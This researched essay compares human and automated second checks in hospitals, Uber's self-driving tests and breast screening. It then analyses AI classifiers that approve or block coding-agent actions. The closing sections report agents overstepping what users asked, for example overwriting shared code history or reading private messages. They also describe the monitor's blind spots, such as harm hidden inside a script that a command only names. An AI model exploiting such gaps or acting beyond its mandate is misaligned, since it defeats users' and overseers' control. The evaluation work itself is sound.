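*Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of health facilities in Ethiopia, also found fewer deaths with the checklist. Its counts appear to refer to facilities rather than patients. Deaths occurred during or soon after surgery in 23 of the 135 that used the checklist (17%) and in 13 of the 30 that did not (43%). Problems with anaesthesia were also less common, but the difference in wound infections was not significant.

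These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit. Facilities that use checklists may also have better staff and equipment. Within one hospital, a team is most likely to skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. If a patient dies during surgery, the team may never reach the final part of the checklist, so the death can cause the incomplete record.

The original eight-hospital study provides little evidence of a simple link between completing all six safety measures and reducing complications. At one hospital, the share of patients who received all six fell from 67.1% to 63.7%, but the complication rate also fell, from 7.5% to 5.5%.

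### Two nurses check the same dose

In many children's hospitals, a second nurse has to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied this rule on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the dose with the patient's medical record to look for errors.

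The rule applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these in some way, but only 36 (1.0%) independently. In nearly all the other double-checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The researchers call this a primed check.

Primed checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is still possible, especially since the comparison group was only 231 doses for which nurses had skipped or not finished the check. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 355 hours in total for the doses that the rule covered.

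Nurses could decide whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for 416. Among these doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may check more carefully when they have chosen to do it. But chance could easily explain the difference between the 11% and the 29%, so the study does not show that voluntary checks work better than compulsory ones. The nurses who asked for a second check may also have been more careful to begin with.

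The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to measure how well such checks work, so it provides little evidence about the independent check that the rules require. It does give a reason to doubt the check that nurses usually perform.

Earlier research has the same gap. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the reviewed studies did not define independent checking or look at how often staff did it.

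Staff may also leave out most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, participants preparing and giving an opioid typically performed only one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. Only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the electronic record.

### What makes a second check independent

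*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, explains how to do an independent check. The second nurse starts from the original order, compares it with the prepared medicine, and looks at her colleague's verification only after finishing her own. If the colleague instead says, "This is 5 mg of morphine, can you check it?", the second nurse will tend to look for 5 mg and may not notice that the doctor ordered 0.5 mg.

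The share of errors that gets past both nurses is:

errors missed by both = share the first nurse misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each nurse would miss 10% of errors if she worked alone. If one nurse's misses have nothing to do with the other's, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second nurse always agrees with the first, 10% get past both, and the second check has added nothing. The second nurse may be good at finding errors in general, but her check helps only if she finds ones her colleague missed.

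Complete independence is hard to achieve even if the nurses never speak. Both can misread the same handwriting or trust the same wrong label.

A second check can make patients less safe. If the first nurse takes less care because a colleague will check her work, she might miss 15% of errors instead of 10%. If the primed colleague then catches only a quarter of those, about 11% of errors get through, slightly more than the 10% that one careful nurse would miss alone.

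Doctors who review AI drafts are much like the primed nurse, because they form expectations from the draft before they look at the patient's notes. Reading the notes first would make their check more independent, but also slower. Independence also matters in breast screening, when a hospital considers replacing one of two radiologists with AI.

A hospital could limit double-checks to high-alert drugs, the ones that do most harm when something goes wrong, and make those checks independent. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends selective use so that checking does not become a ritual. In the paper's survey of Italian newborn units, those that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation detected errors better than those that double-checked every drug. This is weak evidence, because the selective units may also have been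 better at recording errors. If a hospital halved the number of double-checks, each remaining one could take twice as long without increasing the total time spent.

### From two operators to one

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested its automated cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. Software drove the car while a trained operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes this arrangement in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

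At first, a second operator sat in the passenger seat with a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events, such as unexpected behaviour by the software. In September and October 2017, Uber gave this task to the operator behind the wheel. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. With one person per car, it could also run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators per car.

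Uber removed the person in the passenger seat, whose official job was to take notes. The NTSB concluded that this also removed a layer of protection, because a second person can spot a hazard and act on it, and their presence reminds the driver to do her job. The driver also had more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. An attentive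 operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thinks would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The Volvo's own emergency braking also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

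Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency, in case it was a false alarm. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the software did not apply emergency braking to reduce the impact, but left that to the operator.

### How Uber watched the remaining operator

Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

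The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator before the Tempe crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. If she had done this on earlier shifts, even an occasional look at the recordings could have revealed it.

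Uber also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules. Once operators worked alone, nobody else in the car could see what they were doing, so the company had weakened this second safeguard too when it removed the passenger, perhaps without noticing.

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should, usually because it seldom fails. As a system gets better, people become more likely to miss its failures. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, so she had often seen it drive without problems.

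The operator also broke the rules deliberately by streaming a television show, so complacency may not be the whole explanation. But the cases of the other 18 operators suggest that the problem went beyond one careless employee. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

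Uber described the switch to one operator as an operational decision. In its account, the NTSB mentions no trial or safety evaluation before the switch. Uber's testing group had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators again, and the passenger's duties explicitly included watching the road. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and reduced the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

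Uber made these changes together, so its later safety record could not show how much the second operator contributed. A single crash also does not prove that a second operator would have prevented it, since that operator might have been looking at a laptop. Still, a colleague in the car would very likely have objected to a television show playing for 39 minutes.

### Telling a spare check from a necessary one

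The second nurse and Uber's second operator both seemed unnecessary. Errors would probably not rise much if a hospital dropped primed double-checks, because Westbrook and colleagues found little difference between doses with and without them. But the hospital should also consider whether the second nurse deters colleagues from stealing opioids or teaches new nurses how to prepare a dose, since a count of medication errors would not measure either effect.

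Removing a check is also riskier when an organisation weakens another protection at the same time. In an invented example, a car's emergency braking and its operator each miss one hazard in ten, independently of each other, so together they miss one in 100. If the operator becomes less attentive and misses three in ten, together they miss three in 100 instead of one. With the braking switched off, the same lapse raises the number missed from ten in 100 to 30. A company that assesses each cut separately, assuming everything else still works, will underestimate the danger of making both.

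Counting how often a check catches something can be misleading too. If a passenger's presence keeps the driver off her phone, the passenger will rarely need to intervene, and a log of interventions will make the passenger seem useless. Similarly, if an item on a surgical checklist never turns up a missed antibiotic, the hospital may not need the item, or staff may remember the antibiotic because they expect to be asked about it. To tell which, someone has to compare how often things go wrong with and without the check.

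Uber could have made such a comparison while it moved from two operators per car to one over about two months. Its cameras recorded where operators looked, so before removing the second operator from every car, it could have measured what share of the time drivers looked away from the road with and without a colleague beside them. Waiting for a difference in fatal crashes would have taken far too long, since its cars had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

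## Can one radiologist replace two when AI sorts the mammograms?

Uber removed its second operator without testing the change. Breast screening programmes are considering a similar cut, from two radiologists per mammogram to one. Researchers in Sweden did test this cut, in a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. In the group with fewer readings, AI software decided which mammograms still needed two radiologists.

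### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

Double reading is standard in European breast screening programmes. Two radiologists look at each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and the programme either clears her or recalls her for more tests. ECIBC's *Breast cancer screening*, a European Commission guideline, suggests double reading over single reading, with a discussion or further opinion when the two radiologists disagree.

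The second reading finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a combined analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 second readings for each additional cancer, or about 45 hours of work if they read 50 examinations an hour.

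Many countries do not have enough breast radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Their workload will probably grow, because recent guidelines extend screening to more women in their forties and early seventies.

The two readings are not always independent. Germany requires two independent radiologists, but in the Swedish region that ran the trial, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, like a nurse who is told a colleague's result before double-checking it. A programme with independent readers may therefore lose more by dropping one.

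### How the software sorted the examinations

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used software called Transpara to score each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and the 7% or so that scored 10 went to two. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination went to two radiologists as usual.

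Radiologists could see the score while they read. They examined the images first and then, for scores of 8 to 10, switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the flag was obviously a false alarm. They could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Only those with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

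Lång and colleagues reported that radiologists found 244 cancers among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Of these, 208 were in the 2,875 examinations that scored 10, or one cancer in every 14 examinations. Six were in the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, or one in about 5,000, so a second radiologist has very little to find in those.

However, those figures count only the cancers that somebody found. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers had. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening is due. Since over half of them had scored below 10, a single reader might miss some that a second reader would have caught. The researchers had to follow the women for two years to find out.

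### What happened to the women

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

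The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only three cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual five, but the radiologists were finding 6.1 per 1,000.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines the results for the 105,915 women in the final analysis.

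| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | – |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | – |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | – |

Sensitivity is the share of these cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. At 50 readings an hour, that would save about 970 hours, but nobody timed the readings, and those with AI scores and marks may take longer than those without.

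### Not much worse, or better?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, like the trials of simpler treatment for infants. The researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported reading, or about one more for every 2,800 women. They chose this margin by weighing additional interval cancers against the reading work saved, which is a value judgement. The confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had an upper limit of 1.18, just inside the margin of 1.20, so the new procedure passed.

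The procedure passed narrowly because interval cancers are rare. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By the usual approximation, 84 cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit of the confidence interval to about 1.21, and the procedure would have failed. With 93 cancers in each group, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.75 to 1.33. The trial was therefore too small to show non-inferiority if both groups had done equally well, and the procedure passed only because the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

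The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the trial did not establish that the software caused the difference. If the procedures were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. Many reports nevertheless described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, including *MASAI RCT* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes the software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

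The same caution applies to the claim of 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers. The 27% comes from comparing 43 cases with 59, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08. Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

The increase in cancers found at screening is much better established, since its whole confidence interval lies above 1. But the benefit to these women is harder to judge. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening, later still, or never. Earlier detection can make treatment easier and more successful, but it exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment if the cancer would never have caused harm.

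Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance about this second possibility. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. The others were in situ cancers, which had not, and none of the increase in in situ cancers came from the low-grade kind that is least likely to progress. Still, higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears, because most of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

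### Why count interval cancers?

An interval cancer is already a harm, whereas bacteria on nurses' hands may not infect a patient. The woman has the disease after screening cleared her, and such cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. A programme can find more cancers by recalling more women or by detecting harmless growths, so counting interval cancers also tests whether finding more is beneficial.

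But not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). The other 82 looked normal even in hindsight, and some of these cancers may have developed after the screening.

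A second radiologist can catch a cancer only if it is visible on the mammogram, so the 20% margin is more generous than it sounds. If 30% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, a 20% rise in the total would mean that radiologists missed about two-thirds more of the visible ones. In the antibiotic trials, including babies without an infection made the margin more generous in the same way.

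*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the three MASAI analyses had breast cancer mortality or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. The next screening round should help show whether AI-supported reading finds dangerous cancers earlier, because if it does, fewer women should have advanced cancer when they return.

### Reading images and overseeing the software

The radiologist in MASAI read every examination and decided whom to recall, rather than just approving the software's answer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the procedure still requires at least one human radiologist. The trial therefore supports having fewer people read the images, but provides little evidence about letting software clear women on its own or having a person glance at its decisions.

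Radiologists also often disagreed with the software. Among the first 40,000 women, it flagged 490 as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall all of these except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They did not approve the software's flags automatically, but one would need to know how many of the other 301 women later developed cancer to judge whether the radiologists were right.

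Radiologists might also trust low scores too much and miss cancers. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less ready to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. But a rise would mainly indicate too much trust in alarms. Cancers missed through too much trust in low scores might not raise the overall rate of interval cancers if radiologists also missed fewer cancers among women with high scores.

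A radiologist who reads one examination at a time does not oversee the sorting. If the software gave low scores to a certain kind of cancer, she would see those cases months apart, and no second radiologist would read them. To find such a pattern, someone has to track results across thousands of women. Re-reading a sample of low-scoring examinations would reveal little, because radiologists find only one cancer in every 5,000 of them. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are more informative, but they take two years to count, and the company may have updated its software by then.

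Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run new versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This would catch a version that sorts worse, but it could not show whether radiologists respond to it in the same way or come to rely on it too much over the years. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one before-and-after study in which doctors' detection of bowel growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Other changes could explain that fall, but a loss of skill would matter more in a programme with only one reader.

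### How far the result carries

All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö, with one AI product and one type of mammography machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, so a programme that relies on less experienced readers cannot assume that one of them with AI will do as well as two without it. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

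MASAI changed several things at once. Most women in the AI group had one radiologist instead of two, but that radiologist saw the software's score and sometimes its marks, while the control group had no AI. The second reader may therefore still have been useful, since two radiologists with the software might have found even more cancers than one. A programme that adopted the sorting without the marks would be using a procedure the trial did not test.

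### Other ways to use one reader

Some researchers have replaced one of the two radiologists with AI as an independent reader. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, of 55,581 women in Sweden and 15,953 in Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. The studies used a paired design, which compares different combinations of readers on the same women's images. This removes differences between groups of women, but a radiologist may read differently when she knows that no colleague will check the images after her.

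A more independent reader also disagrees with the other reader more often. A British study applied Google's AI to 115,973 old screening examinations. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that the AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. But according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, a third expert had to settle disagreements more often when one of the two readers was AI, which uses up some of the time saved.

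An evaluation in Scotland tested an AI program called Mia with 10,889 women. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that cancer detection rose by 10.4% and that workload could fall by more than 30%. The company that developed Mia helped lead the evaluation. These results are consistent with MASAI's, but none of these studies randomly assigned women to one reader or two.

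### What screening programmes are doing

Italy has moved towards the Swedish approach. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten scientific societies want AI to decide whether each mammogram gets one reader or two. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* calls this a first in Europe and cites the shortage of doctors as one reason.

Many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Lång, who led MASAI, says in it that starting is fairly easy because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. In ecancer's report, she also calls for continuous monitoring, which will take considerably more work.

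The United Kingdom is running a larger trial first. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites are due to take part over three years, to test whether most images need only one specialist. If half the women had each procedure, and interval cancers were as common as in MASAI's control group, two equally good procedures would give a confidence interval of about 0.89 to 1.12. That would be precise enough to rule out a 20% increase without a lucky result in the AI group.

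## Can an automated check replace approval prompts that users click through?

In MASAI, software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one always did. By contrast, Claude Code, a coding agent whose users approve 97% of its permission prompts, now has an auto mode in which a second AI model decides whether most risky commands may run, usually without a person seeing them first. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, citing an experiment in which the model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

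### How auto mode decides

In manual mode, Claude Code can read the project's files without approval, but it must ask before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or use the network.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a mode that replaces these prompts. Auto mode lets actions that change nothing, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. It does the same for edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action. Its rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending files outside the user's systems and turning off security logs.

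The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage would block the action, the second looks at the same information and reasons step by step before making a final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text that commands return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve something, and removed the returned text because it might contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore has less information than an attentive user could have. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

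When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest permission rules, such as those that let any Python program run. For people with such rules, the classifier checks commands that nobody was checking before.

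### The error rates in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked by mistake | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

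The second stage cuts mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also makes the classifier miss more than twice as many real cases of overreach. Anthropic accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for fewer interruptions, as a hospital might when it shortens a check.

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

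In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to infer whether the request included that, which the user already knows.

Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action. The case for making it everyone's default therefore depended on how carefully people review actions, which the March tests did not measure.

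### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that auto mode stayed optional for large organisations at first, to give their administrators time to evaluate it.

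The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found in November that interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions without a user present still started in manual mode, as did a configuration for customers who handle US medical records.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, for the same individual and Team plans. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the published data covered only Claude Code. People may use the other apps to manage email or documents rather than code, so results from coding sessions are weaker evidence about those apps.

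### One dangerous command

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

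The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed, from which one can work out the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing the tester with the classifier would stop 800 commands that the tester had approved, but let through six that the tester had stopped. Blocking every command that either one flagged would stop 943 and raise the detection rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

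The person would catch one additional dangerous command for about every 175 dangerous commands, a very small gain for the effort. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), users would answer about 175,000 prompts for each additional catch. At five seconds per prompt, that would take over 240 hours.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, blocking only 5.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Some commands were probably harder than others for both to recognize as dangerous. Similarly, a second nurse adds little if he or she tends to miss the same errors as the first.

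Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with reviewers getting tired, which Turan's simulation had to assume. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the gap between people and the classifier, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

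### Were the testers a fair comparison?

The testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. In interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, people said they looked more closely when a task was important or an action could have serious consequences, and less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. A developer with her own database at stake might therefore block more than the 13.6% that the testers blocked. But she would need a rate more than six times theirs to match the classifier, and after months of harmless prompts she might be less careful than someone who knows she is being evaluated.

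The experiment also understates what an attentive owner could add, because the testers had no real wishes for the agent to exceed. A stranger can recognise a clearly dangerous command, but most of the misses Anthropic examined in March were about whether the user had agreed to an action, and a user who reads the prompt is best placed to know that.

Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the test and sells the product. Its article does not list the commands or give the number of different ones, so outsiders can't check how closely they match what the classifier's rules describe. If the testers saw only a few different commands, the 89% could depend heavily on one or two of them. The 89% also doesn't measure false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that false alarms are rare, but it comes from a different test of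 an earlier version.

These problems make the 89% less certain than the number of testers suggests. They are unlikely to reverse a result of 800 against six for people who click as the testers did. However, the experiment had no group of careful reviewers, so it cannot show that the classifier is better than the full procedure carried out as written.

### People who refused more often

People blocked far more in an independent experiment with a different kind of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these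 seven, or 68% if we exclude a harmless phone call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a coding agent shows a command. Overreach was also common (seven in 18 actions), and the session was too short for much fatigue. The comparison shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention, although it doesn't show which of these factors mattered most. A manufacturer could therefore try improving the prompts before abandoning them.

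In a second group, a model let eight of the actions through and asked the participants about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9%. Having fewer decisions did not visibly improve their judgement, although 18 prompts may be too few for the reduction to matter.

If the model had blocked those 10 actions, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the user needed. Claude Code's classifier does block actions instead of only passing them to the user, so how much its mistakes matter depends on whether the agent can find another way to do the job.

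### Harm in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

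This evidence is useful because it comes from users doing their own work, but they were not randomly assigned to a permission mode. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users already followed similar advice, manual sessions would have involved more live databases and more opportunities for serious harm, regardless of how well the prompts worked.

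Flagging could also distort the comparison. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the automatic ones, 63 flagged manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 flagged automatic sessions (2.4% of 3,000) would contain serious harm. Auto mode would look better among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. The true flagging rates could just as well favour auto mode, but Anthropic's article doesn't give them.

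A model that grades harm may miss the same things as the model that decides what to block. If so, auto mode's 2.4% would leave out some of the harm that got past the classifier. A blind human review of a sample would help show whether this happened.

### Danger that the command doesn't show

The testers' commands were obviously dangerous, but a command that looks routine can also start a harmful script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on both kinds. In a broad set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. In 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a program, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

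These results are much weaker than 89%, but they do not measure how auto mode performs with Anthropic's own models, because Wu and colleagues ran it with an agent and a classifier from other companies. Their runs without approval also took place outside Claude Code, so some of the difference may come from the surrounding software. The hidden-harm result still points to a weakness in the design, because neither a classifier nor a person can judge a program's contents from a command that only names the program.

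Wu and colleagues propose running each command in a sealed-off copy of the workspace first. The system then shows the approving model what the command changed, and either keeps the changes or undoes them. When they replaced Claude Code's usual check with this one, harm occurred in 10.0% of the broad set and 6.9% of the hidden-harm tasks. Because they tested their own method, other researchers should test it too. The check can't undo anything that has already left the copy, such as a message to a customer. Information about what a command changed could also improve the prompts that people see.

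The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote the day after Anthropic's August announcement that he fully accepted auto mode was better than constant prompts, but that it would still have let through 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. Anthropic had hired outside firms to attack auto mode, with strong but not perfect results, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limits the damage from commands that both the classifier and the user misjudge.

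### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit the project's files but cannot use the network. To do anything outside the sandbox, it has to ask for approval. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. The sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*.

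*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. A person therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

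The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely obstructs users, but is only weak evidence of safety. If a user approved a dangerous command without reading it, a reviewer that also approved it would count as correct.

The better evidence on safety comes from artificial cases in which the agent went too far, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them. This is close to the 89% for Anthropic's classifier, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures don't show which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues argue, plausibly, that frequent prompts drive users to turn off protection or approve things they don't understand. But they report no test of how many of these actions people would have stopped, so their figures don't measure how much safety the change adds.

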